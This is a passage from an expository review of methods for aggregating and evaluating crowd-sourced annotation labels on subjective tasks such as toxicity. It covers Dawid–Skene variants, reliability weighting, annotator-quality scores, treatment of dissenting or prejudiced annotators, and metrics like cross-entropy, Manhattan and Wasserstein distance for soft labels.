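As in the earlier formula for equally accurate annotators, only the difference between the two vote counts matters, so a hundred annotators split 51 to 49 would also produce 98.8%.

If the comment has one true label and the annotators err independently, the calculation correctly gives the probability that this label is "not toxic". It does not measure the share of people who consider the comment toxic, and anyone who reads it as a soft label will think that almost nobody does. When Ueda and colleagues simulated 15 annotators and 1,000 items on which opinion was split 70 to 30, vote shares reflected the split, while Dawid–Skene gave much more extreme estimates.

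They propose a variant called Soft Dawid–Skene. The ordinary model assumes that each item has one true class, which all its annotators are trying to report. The soft version gives each item a true soft label $Z_j$ instead. It's as if each annotator drew a class at random from those shares and then reported it with their usual errors:

$$P(x_{ij}=l) = \sum_k \pi^{(i)}_{kl}\, Z_{jk}.$$

In the example, let $z$ be the true share for "toxic". Annotators who are 90% accurate would call the comment toxic with probability $0.9z + 0.1(1-z)$. Setting this equal to the observed vote share of 40% gives $z = 0.375$. Soft Dawid–Skene would therefore estimate 37.5% toxic, close to the vote share, whereas ordinary Dawid–Skene estimates 1.2%.

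Ueda and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data in which 1,000 annotators, about 90% accurate on average, all labelled 100 items. Opinion was fairly evenly divided on most items. The mean absolute error of the estimated soft labels was 0.016 for Soft Dawid–Skene, 0.021 for plain vote shares and 0.414 for ordinary Dawid–Skene. Soft Dawid–Skene had an advantage because the simulation generated the labels from that same model, yet it beat vote shares by only half a percentage point. It did better because random errors pull every vote share towards one half, and a model that accounts for the error rate can undo this.

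The large error of ordinary Dawid–Skene doesn't depend on fine details of the simulation. Rounding every item to 0 or 1 would give an error of about 0.41 on these data, so the model's probabilities were hardly more informative about opinion than hard labels. Two other models based on Dawid–Skene did equally badly. These items had no right answers, so the test doesn't show that Dawid–Skene is poor at finding them.

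Soft Dawid–Skene has a clearer advantage when some annotators answer at random. When Ueda and colleagues added up to 1,000 such annotators to 1,000 ordinary ones, the error grew for vote shares but rose relatively little for Soft Dawid–Skene. However, the method still uses a confusion matrix for every annotator, which takes a lot of data to estimate and can record a group's regular dissent as error. It also doesn't correct for an overrepresented group on its own, so Ueda and colleagues test separate corrections for that.

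### Where reliability weighting beats majority voting

The case for reliability weighting is strongest on tasks with right answers. Wullschleger and colleagues compared methods on six datasets with correct labels from experts or other sources. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missing items of a class and wrongly assigning other items to it, and equals 1 when every label is correct. The table orders the datasets by the standard deviation of annotators' accuracy, in percentage points.

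| Task | Spread of accuracy | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genres of music clips | 24 | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 17 | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Animals that look alike | 15 | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.823 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 12 | 10.0 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.922 |
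| Photographs (CIFAR-10N) | 6 | 3.0 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 6 | 51.4 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 |

The gains are clear on the first three datasets, where annotators differed most. On the fourth they are small enough to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10H, where the average annotator was 95% accurate, majority voting left almost no room for improvement. On CIFAR-10N, Dawid–Skene did slightly but reliably worse than majority voting. A plausible reason is that with ten classes it must estimate 90 separate probabilities per annotator, from only about 200 labels each on average. GLAD and MACE estimate fewer numbers and did as well as majority voting. When Wullschleger and colleagues made some annotators in the animal dataset answer at random, the advantage over majority voting grew with the number of random annotators.

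Better labels helped the models trained on them, though not always. With Dawid–Skene labels instead of majority labels, a classifier's F1 score rose from 0.635 to 0.677 on music and from 0.798 to 0.819 on animals, but fell from 0.914 to 0.905 on CIFAR-10N. Small differences like these can change when the training settings are tuned, which Wullschleger and colleagues did not do. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) compared 13 ways of training on crowd labels and found that tuning could change their ranking. On one dataset of news articles, the best method under default settings fell to fifth place after tuning, and the ninth rose to first.

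Singer and colleagues made a broader comparison in their study of imbalanced labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct labels within each class, averaged over the classes. Across 16 datasets with two classes, Dawid–Skene averaged 0.844 and majority voting 0.809. Dawid–Skene also found 81% of the items in the rarer class, against 73% for majority voting. This could matter for categories such as threats, which majority voting may make rarer. Dawid–Skene had no advantage on the two datasets with fewer than five labels per item (0.785 against 0.786), where GLAD fell to 0.732. But on three sparse datasets with more than two classes, Dawid–Skene scored 0.772 against 0.721 for majority voting, so weighting can still help when items have few labels.

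Older evidence is less favourable. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, found that most such models did worse than majority voting on datasets with many labels per item. Singer and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene did better than majority voting on 11 two-class datasets with at least ten labels per item, averaging 0.851 against 0.801. The studies used different data, and when each item has many labels, a model can improve on majority voting only if the majority is still often wrong.

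The way a project turns reliability into weights also matters. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated annotators who match product names to price categories. Using a simple running score for each annotator directly as a vote weight barely improved on majority voting, while Dawid–Skene recovered the labels much better.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, gives a useful way to think about when weighting pays off. The paper concerns language models that rate texts, but the same trade-off applies to people. Ignoring differences in reliability costs a fixed amount of accuracy, $\Delta$, however many items there are. Estimating reliability from $N$ items costs about $\kappa/N$, where $\kappa$ depends on the model and the raters. Weighting therefore wins once

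$$N > \frac{\kappa}{\Delta}.$$

If raters are nearly alike, $\Delta$ is close to zero and the project needs a very large dataset to benefit. A model with more numbers to estimate generally has a larger $\kappa$. Ahn proves that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items as a model that uses the order of the rating scale, even when both models are correct. On the sarcasm dataset's six-point scale, Dawid–Skene would need to estimate 30 probabilities per annotator from an average of about 37 labels.

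These accuracy results all come from tasks with an answer key, where a dissenting label is either right or wrong. They don't show that weighting improves labels for toxicity or offence, where a better fit to the consensus may only mean that the model gave dissenters less weight.

### Models with more than one group of annotators

One response is to drop the assumption that every item has a single correct answer. In *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, Tian and Zhu consider subjective tasks that have several reasonable answers, with annotators divided into "schools of thought" around them. Their model rates annotators as more reliable if they regularly belong to larger groups that share an answer, and items as clearer if people form large groups on them. An annotator whose minority view is shared by others is therefore rated as more reliable than one whose answers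 resemble nobody else's.

This distinguishes an annotator with idiosyncratic answers from one who shares a view with others, but it still favours large groups. In the ten-annotator example, one member of group A gives the same answer as the members of group B, so the split is four against six. If that happened on most comments, the model would still rate group B as less reliable, even though it need not treat the group's answer as wrong. The approach also works better when there are many possible answers. With only two, even an annotator who clicks at random always agrees with one of the two groups, and often with the larger one.

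Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, group annotators for a different reason, which is that individual confusion matrices are unreliable when each annotator has labelled few items. Their model assigns each annotator to a community whose members have similar confusion matrices, so that estimates for people with little data also draw on the labels of others who label alike. If the three members of group B had labelled 20 comments each, the model could estimate their shared habits from 60 labels.

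The communities may correspond to viewpoint groups, and a researcher could inspect them to learn that group B exists. But the model still assumes one true label per item, so it would represent group B as a community that mislabels harmless comments as toxic, and it would need less data to do so than ordinary Dawid–Skene. Finding a viewpoint group preserves its views only if the method can output more than one answer per item. Some later methods cluster annotators in a similar way but train a separate classifier for each cluster.

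### The "surprisingly popular" answer

On factual questions, Dawid–Skene can give an informed minority more weight, but only if their answers to other items agree with the consensus often enough to reveal their skill. If most people are wrong about the items that require expertise, the experts look unreliable. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a rule that needs no record of past answers. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

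For example, suppose 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and people predict on average that 75% will say so. "No" wins because it received 35% of the votes when people expected only 25%, and it is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works because people who know the right answer also know that many others don't, so they predict many wrong answers. People who think the capital is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement. The average prediction therefore understates how many people know the right answer.

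The same could happen with the ten annotators if the comment contains a slur that only group B recognises. Suppose group A's members expect 10% of annotators to say "toxic", and group B's members, who know the slur is obscure, expect 30%. The average prediction is 16%. The actual share is 40%, so "toxic" wins even though the annotators voted 6 to 4 against it.

The rule requires an extra question for every item, and it assumes that people who think they have inside knowledge usually do. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and correctly predict that 10% will endorse it, while everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, so the rule selects the theory because its actual support is higher than predicted.

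The rule also doesn't settle disputes about values. If both groups understood the comment and differed only in their thresholds for toxicity, the same votes and predictions would still make "toxic" the winner. If group A then learned how group B felt and everyone predicted 45%, "not toxic" would win, even though nobody had changed their mind about the comment.

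## How can a real difference of viewpoint be told from a mistake?

Suppose two annotators call a comment toxic and a third calls it harmless. The labels alone don't show whether the third annotator missed a slur or understood the comment but has a higher threshold for toxicity.

Collecting labels for more comments doesn't necessarily help a project tell a difference of viewpoint from a mistake. Suppose it draws three annotators from a large pool for each comment. If they all share one standard but make mistakes 20% of the time, 48% of comments will get a split vote. If nobody makes mistakes but 20% of the pool hold the opposite view on every comment, the figure is also 48%. The project can tell these cases apart only if it records who gave each label, because everyone makes occasional mistakes, whereas a minority view comes from the same people each time. Even then, someone who disagrees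 every time may have misunderstood the instructions.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt}).$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the broadly shared interpretation of item $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s lasting departure from it. The other terms are the item's ambiguity ($\beta_j$), the annotator's general habits, such as strictness ($\rho_i$), and momentary slips ($\sigma_{ijt}$). A difference of viewpoint belongs in $\delta_{ij}$ and a misclick in $\sigma_{ijt}$. If each annotator labels an item only once, every label has its own $\delta_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ijt}$, so no calculation can separate them. A project has to collect more information to do that, such as annotators' reasons or repeated answers.

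### Asking for reasons

The most direct approach is to ask annotators why they chose a label and, later, whether they still find the reason convincing. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They could choose more than one label and explained each in a sentence, which produced 1,933 label–explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

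Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if, in a second round, everyone who gave it no longer supports their own explanation. For one item, four annotators read "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility" and judged whether the students will be delighted. One chose entailment because "savor" implies delight, and two chose neutral. The fourth chose contradiction, taking "savor" to mean "understand", but later rejected that explanation, so contradiction counts as an error. In the second round, two annotators accepted the case for entailment and the other two the case for neutral, so both labels remained.

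| Answers kept | Label–explanation pairs | Distinct labels, summed over items | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round answers | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Those their authors upheld | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three annotators upheld | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

Annotators did not uphold 11.4% of their own pairs, and 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. On 188 items, at least one annotator did not uphold an earlier answer, though another annotator often still supported the same label. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variety remained.

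Labels that few annotators chose were often defensible. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them, starting with the fewest. Of the first 100, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Deleting the first 100 would have removed more defensible labels than errors.

The test can still misjudge answers. Annotators saw everyone's explanations when they reconsidered their own, so a change of mind may reflect deference to the others. Someone who misunderstands what "neutral" means may also uphold the same wrong answer twice. Relying on the other annotators' judgement instead would bring back the problem of majority voting. Of the 153 neutral answers that failed either test, 92 failed only because the others rejected them, even though their own authors upheld them. The method also takes roughly 20 minutes of annotators' time per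 item. The shared task that Leonardelli and colleagues organised used only the first round of this dataset, so its examples of disagreement include answers that their own authors later rejected.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the second-round judgements and concluded that stable differences between annotators explain the disagreement better than a single shared truth. The evidence is fairly weak. The largest source of variation was how readily each person approved explanations in general (standard deviation 1.08), which may reflect strictness rather than viewpoint. Differences between items were almost as large (0.97). The variation that depended on who was judging whom was smaller (0.48), and in four of the 16 pairings annotators were judging themselves. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns could come from shared shortcuts or training, and that the patterns do not prove that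 several answers are valid.

A cheaper way to collect reasons is to have annotators highlight the words that led to their label. HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, contains such highlights from three annotators per post, who chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, argued that if careless reading caused the disagreement, annotators who chose different labels should highlight different words. They examined posts that some annotators labelled "hate speech" and the rest labelled "offensive". In 58.2% of pairs with different labels, more than half of the words that either annotator highlighted were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

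This suggests that many of the annotators had at least read the posts, but it is weak evidence that they held different standards. Pairs who chose the same label had no more overlap in what they highlighted than pairs who chose different labels (averages of 0.568 and 0.586, p = 0.77). If a post contains one slur, almost anyone who reads it will highlight the slur, even someone who then clicks the wrong button or confuses the two definitions. The test also leaves out posts that anyone labelled normal, which is the label an annotator who missed the abuse would choose. With only three annotators, a 2–1 split has a single dissenter, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that this person may have misread the post.

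### Asking the same person again

People often give definite answers even when they disagree with one another. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses. This suggests that much of the variation came from differences between annotators rather than from individual indecision. Asking the same annotators again shows whether they give the same answers.

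Suppose a member of group B from the ten-annotator example labels the comment three times, months apart, and answers "toxic" each time. If this person considered the comment harmless and misclicked 10% of the time, all three answers would be "toxic" only once in a thousand cases. Misclicks are therefore a very unlikely explanation. A misunderstanding is still possible, because someone who mistakes an innocent phrase for a slur will probably do so every time.

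In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators scored photographs again after five months. The rank correlation between a person's old and new scores was 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different people's scores. A standard correction from measurement theory divides 0.67 by 0.788, giving a correlation of about 0.85 between people's stable views. By this rough estimate, about half of the apparent disagreement between people came from their own inconsistency.

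Annotators can be inconsistent without being careless. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert repeated the work after intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries stayed much the same, but Cohen's kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had designed the categories. In two of the myths, the expert tended to start the same function one step earlier or later, which looks more like reinterpretation than random labeling. The study covers one person and an unusual task, so it shows only that a knowledgeable annotator can be this inconsistent.

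A careless annotator can also pass a consistency test. Someone who always clicks "not toxic" without reading is perfectly consistent. Someone who chooses it at random for 90% of comments will repeat their answer on 82% of them, as often as a careful annotator who slips 10% of the time. Kappa can distinguish these two. If a fifth of the comments are toxic, it would be zero for the random clicker and about 0.53 for the careful annotator. Kappa is less useful for detecting annotators who copy their answers from a chatbot. The language models in the study by Shvets had kappas of 0.50 to 0.85 with their own earlier labels, though their runs were almost simultaneous.

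### Attention checks and quality scores

Many projects include attention checks, which are items with a known answer, such as an instruction to choose "toxic". These can catch people who aren't reading, but careful people sometimes fail them too. If careful annotators slip on 5% of checks and must pass all three, the project will exclude about 14% of them, while 12.5% of people who click at random between two buttons will pass. A check can also favour one viewpoint. If the check is a comment that group A considers obviously harmless, members of group B may fail for answering honestly.

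Penalties for wrong answers can hide disagreement. Munir and colleagues report that annotators in insecure work often give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing income. An annotator who disagrees but answers this way looks reliable, and their real view never enters the data.

Other methods estimate quality from the labels. The CrowdTruth scores, which Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) define in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, aim to avoid blaming annotators for ambiguous items or treating items as ambiguous because of poor annotators. When each annotator chooses one label, the clarity of item $j$ is

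$$U_j = \frac{\sum_{i \ne k} s_{ik}(j)\,Q_i Q_k}{\sum_{i \ne k} Q_i Q_k},$$

where $s_{ik}(j)$ is 1 if annotators $i$ and $k$ chose the same label and 0 otherwise, and $Q_i$ is the quality of annotator $i$. An annotator's quality is their average agreement with each of the others, multiplied by their average similarity to the others' combined labels. Clear items count for more in both averages. A further score measures how consistently annotators use each label. All the scores start at 1, and the method recalculates them until they stop changing.

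*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) illustrates the effect with 20 annotators. If 19 choose one label and one chooses another, the item's initial clarity is 0.90, and the dissenter's quality falls sharply. If the 20 are spread evenly over ten labels, clarity is about 0.05, and disagreement lowers their quality only slightly.

This protects people who disagree about confusing items, but it can still rank a careful annotator who disagrees with the others below someone who doesn't read the comments. Suppose the ten annotators label a large set of comments without making mistakes. Both groups agree that 10% of the comments are toxic and 60% are harmless, but only group B calls the remaining 30% toxic. An eleventh annotator always clicks "not toxic" without reading. The quality scores settle at about 0.93 for members of group A, 0.76 for the eleventh annotator and 0.67 for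 members of group B. A project that removed the three lowest scorers would lose all of group B and keep the annotator who doesn't read.

Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement between annotators can also reveal like-minded communities. This method would identify group B, whose members always agree with one another, but two people who click "not toxic" on every item would look like a community too. A real viewpoint doesn't have to match a demographic group. *Who and What?* (2026) finds that much of the variation in labels may come from individuals reacting differently to certain items, and not from annotators' characteristics alone.

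*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested CrowdTruth, average kappa and MACE, the model that treats errors as guesses, on two datasets. The datasets' creators had already used several kinds of evidence to identify spammers, people who submit worthless answers. They found 19 among the 123 annotators in the DICES chatbot safety data and 40 among 207 people in a survey about crowd work. Most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out gave unusually repetitive answers rather than random ones.

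In the survey data, no method classified people more accurately than assuming everyone was honest. In DICES, MACE and kappa did slightly better than that assumption, but only if they removed few people, ideally the lowest-scoring 2–4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the honest annotators. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed to detect them, as in the example above.

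### Two kinds of guidelines

Whether an annotator's sincere, stable disagreement is a mistake also depends on what annotators were asked to do. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which annotators are encouraged to report their own beliefs, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they must apply one standard whatever they believe.

Under descriptive guidelines, a member of group B who sincerely finds the comment toxic is correct to label it toxic. The label would be a mistake only if it didn't match what the annotator believed. Low agreement doesn't show that annotators did badly, because there is no outside answer to check their labels against. Such a dataset works like an opinion survey, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative one would need dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item.

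Under prescriptive guidelines, flagging a comment is a mistake if the written standard permits the comment, even if the annotator is sincere. But no guidelines cover every case, and annotators use their own judgement where there are gaps.

Many projects don't make clear whether annotators should apply a definition or give their own opinion. In the experiment described earlier, some annotators received only a short definition of hate speech and others reported their personal feelings, but there was no systematic difference in which posts divided each group. Someone who analyses data from such projects later can't tell whether a dissenter was expressing an opinion or misapplying the definition.

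### Should every viewpoint count?

Some sincere, stable viewpoints are prejudices. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and complete a questionnaire measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. People who scored higher on this scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found weaker associations in the same direction.

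The results for African American English were less clear. In the second study, conservative annotators rated posts in this dialect as more offensive and more racist. Röttger and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic, but Sap and colleagues found that annotators' race made no significant difference to these ratings.

The argument against counting every viewpoint equally is that a toxicity label is partly a judgement about harm to other people. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists may be poorly placed to judge how a racist post affects its targets, yet pooling gives that person influence over what those targets see. Sap and colleagues want designers to shift power towards the targets of oppression. They also found signs that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, reflected prejudiced ratings. For anti-Black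 posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

However, it is hard to exclude prejudice without excluding other views. Annotators who supported free speech (−0.47) or conservative politics (−0.44) also tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, so a rule against lenient annotators would remove some free-speech advocates along with racists. A project could instead exclude people by their answers to the racism questionnaire, but those answers account for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. Excluding people this way would also let the project's staff decide which beliefs disqualify an annotator, and another project could do the same to exclude group B.

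The case for including everyone is strongest when the purpose is to record what people think. An opinion survey that leaves out prejudiced people will misstate how divided opinion is. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. But recording a view accurately doesn't make it right, and a moderation system doesn't have to give every recorded view equal influence.

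A company that wants to remove racist posts can say so in its guidelines and treat labels that contradict them as mistakes. If it instead removes dissenting annotators as "low quality", it may get similar labels, but it presents a moral decision as a technical one.

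## How can methods be scored when there is no agreed right answer?

Researchers usually test a classifier by comparing its answers with labels held out from training. On a subjective task, those test labels are often majority votes, so a method scores well by reproducing the majority. In the ten-annotator example, a model that answers "not toxic" is marked correct and one that answers "toxic" is marked wrong, although four of the ten annotators chose "toxic". Majority voting itself always gets a perfect score on such a test, because it produced the test labels. As datasets with several labels per item became more common, *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argued that the logical next step was to account for disagreement in testing too.

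### Majority vote always wins on average agreement

Scoring each output against every annotator's own label still favours majority vote. A rule that outputs one label per item agrees only with the annotators who chose that label. Majority vote outputs the label that the most annotators chose, so no other such rule can have higher average agreement.

So if an alternative rule agrees with the annotators less often than majority vote does, that is not evidence against it. But the proof covers only the annotators who labelled the item, not the wider pool they came from.

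Other single-label rules can do better on other measures, such as accuracy for the worst-served group. In the example, "not toxic" matches six of the seven labels from group A (86%) and none from group B, while "toxic" matches one of group A's labels (14%) and all of group B's. The worst-served group's accuracy is therefore 0% for "not toxic" and 14% for "toxic", even though "not toxic" has higher average agreement (60% against 40%). If a project decided many such comments by coin toss, each group would agree with half of the decisions on average. No rule can do better for the worst-served group here, but few people would want to moderate comments this way.

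A project has to justify its fairness measure before a good score on it counts in a method's favour. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without specifying what result would be fair. The project also has to decide in advance which groups matter, and small groups supply few labels to score against.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

When a method outputs a soft label, researchers can measure how far it is from the annotators' soft label. Let $p_k$ be the share of annotators who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ the predicted share. Common measures include

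$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k, \qquad \text{KL divergence} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}, \qquad \text{Manhattan distance} = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

KL divergence is cross-entropy minus the cross-entropy of a perfect prediction. Lower is better for all three. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposes soft accuracy, $\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$, which is the share of the distribution that the prediction gets right. When each annotator gives one label, it equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance. The paper compares soft accuracy with a score derived from Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. Both scores equal 1 for a perfect prediction.

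The table gives the results for the example comment, which 40% of annotators called toxic.

| Predicted share for "toxic" | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Manhattan distance | Soft accuracy | Jensen–Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1.2% (Dawid–Skene, all annotators 90% accurate) | 1.78 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
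| 0% (certain "not toxic") | infinite | infinite | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 100% (certain "toxic") | infinite | infinite | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A majority label scores badly on these measures. But if a method must output a single label, its soft accuracy is the share of annotators who chose that label, so majority vote is again the best choice.

Kurniawan and colleagues prove that the Jensen–Shannon score is never lower than soft accuracy, and warn that it can be close to its maximum for a wrong prediction. In the table, a prediction that is ten points off scores 0.99. In their simulations, the two scores nearly always ranked predictions alike (correlations above 0.9), so the main difference is how easy they are to interpret. Soft accuracy correlated much less strongly with ordinary accuracy against majority labels (from about zero to 0.73). Those simulations used random predictions, though,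 and these two measures would probably agree more about trained models.

On a rating scale, it also matters how far a prediction is from the annotators' ratings. In the earlier sarcasm example, four annotators rated a reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 out of 6. Manhattan distance is 2, its maximum, whether a model is certain of a 4 or a 6. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Moving everything to 4 takes an average of 2.25 steps, and moving it to 6 takes 4.25, so the prediction of 4 gets the better score.

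### Why LeWiDi dropped cross-entropy

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions in which teams predict annotators' disagreements on the same datasets. For the second edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) made cross-entropy the main measure and reported scores against majority labels only as extra information. They had picked the label at random when the votes on an item tied, so a model could match that label only by luck.

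For the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. They cite a 2024 analysis in which Rizzi and colleagues found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan distance is better suited to tasks with two classes. Rizzi and colleagues also found that all the measures they examined have limitations when there are more than two classes.

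One problem with cross-entropy is that even a perfect prediction gets a higher (worse) score on a divided item than on a unanimous one. In 2023, the best score was 0.185 on a set of conversations with chatbots and 0.472 on a set of tweets. Labels were unanimous for 86% of the items in the first set and 42% in the second. Almost 30% of the tweets had a 3–2 split and almost 30% had a 4–1 split, so even a model that predicted the exact share of each label for every tweet would have scored about 0.34 on the whole set.

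Cross-entropy can also give very different scores to errors of the same size. For the example comment, predictions of 5% and 75% "toxic" are both 35 points off. The first has a cross-entropy of 1.23 and the second 0.95, so the second scores better even though it gets the majority wrong. KL divergence has the same problem because it equals cross-entropy minus a constant for each item.

But Manhattan distance can favour a wrong prediction when there are few annotators. Suppose 20% of a large pool would call a comment toxic, and three annotators drawn from that pool supply the test labels. A model that predicts 0% has an average distance of 0.400 from their soft label, while one that predicts the correct 20% has an average of 0.410. The wrong prediction scores better because the soft label is most often 0%. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because, on average, it is lowest when a model predicts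 the true share, however few annotators there are.

### Scoring predictions for individual annotators

Some models predict each annotator's label, and the 2025 competition scored them by the share of labels they got wrong. Predicting "not toxic" for all ten annotators gives an error of 40%. Predicting "toxic" for group B and "not toxic" for group A gives 10%, because the model is wrong only about group A's lone dissenter. Such a model can do better than majority vote because it can give different answers for different annotators.

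For ratings, the organisers divided the average error by the length of the scale. If a model predicted 1 for all four annotators in the sarcasm example, its errors would be 0, 2, 0 and 1. The average is 0.75, and dividing it by the scale's length of five gives 15%.

A method's score also depends on whether each label or each annotator counts equally. Suppose one annotator supplied 1,000 labels and nine others supplied ten each. If a model correctly predicts 90% of the first annotator's labels and half of everyone else's, it is right about 87% of all labels, but its average accuracy per annotator is only 54%. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) therefore scores each annotator separately and averages the results, so that high accuracy on prolific annotators' labels doesn't hide poor predictions for the rest. However, scores for annotators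 with few labels are noisy.

### More items or more annotators?

The annotators' soft label is an estimate of how the wider pool would label the comment. If a share $p$ of the pool would choose "toxic" and $n$ annotators label the comment, the standard error of the observed share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a true share of 40%, that is 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with a hundred. A model that predicted the true share exactly would still be an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the soft label of five annotators, and about 0.08 from that of a hundred.

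These errors partly average out over many items, so a project with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more annotators per item. For average agreement with individual annotators, the calculation is simple. If a project buys $B$ labels and collects $K$ per item from different people, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{annotators}}}{B},$$

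where $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is how much agreement varies between items and $\sigma^2_{\text{annotators}}$ is how much it varies between people labelling the same item. This is smallest when $K=1$, so a new item is always worth more than another opinion on an old one. The formula doesn't apply to Manhattan distance. With one annotator per item, every soft label is 0% or 100%, and the test can't show whether a model predicts splits correctly.

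Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. One simulated model drew its answers from the annotators' distribution, and the other drew from that distribution mixed with 30% noise. They looked for the smallest budget at which a significance test could distinguish the two models, and the number of labels per item that worked best at that budget. The results for three subjective datasets were as follows.

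| Dataset | Accuracy against majority labels: budget | Best number per item | Manhattan distance: budget | Best number per item | Number per item with the narrowest confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 5 |
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 7 |
| Offensive text, annotators from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |

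The last column also refers to Manhattan distance. Accuracy works best with one or two labels per item, partly because large crowds help the worse model. Collecting more answers hides that model's noise, as long as its most common answer matches the annotators' most common answer.

The recommendation to collect 80 or more labels per item for Manhattan distance should be treated with caution. At 120 labels per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers only about eight comments. Eight may be enough to detect the worse model in the simulation, where noise affects its answers in the same way on all kinds of items. Real models often fail on particular topics, and a test with eight comments would miss most of them. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were annotators, so part of the benefit may come from measuring the models more precisely through repeated answers, which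 a model that outputs probabilities wouldn't need.

The confidence intervals were narrowest at five to seven labels per item, which suggests using far fewer labels per item than the significance tests do. In one simulation based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 labels in total, the better model had the lower Manhattan distance 86% of the time with one label per item and 87% of the time with 250. The figure fell to about 77% between those two extremes.

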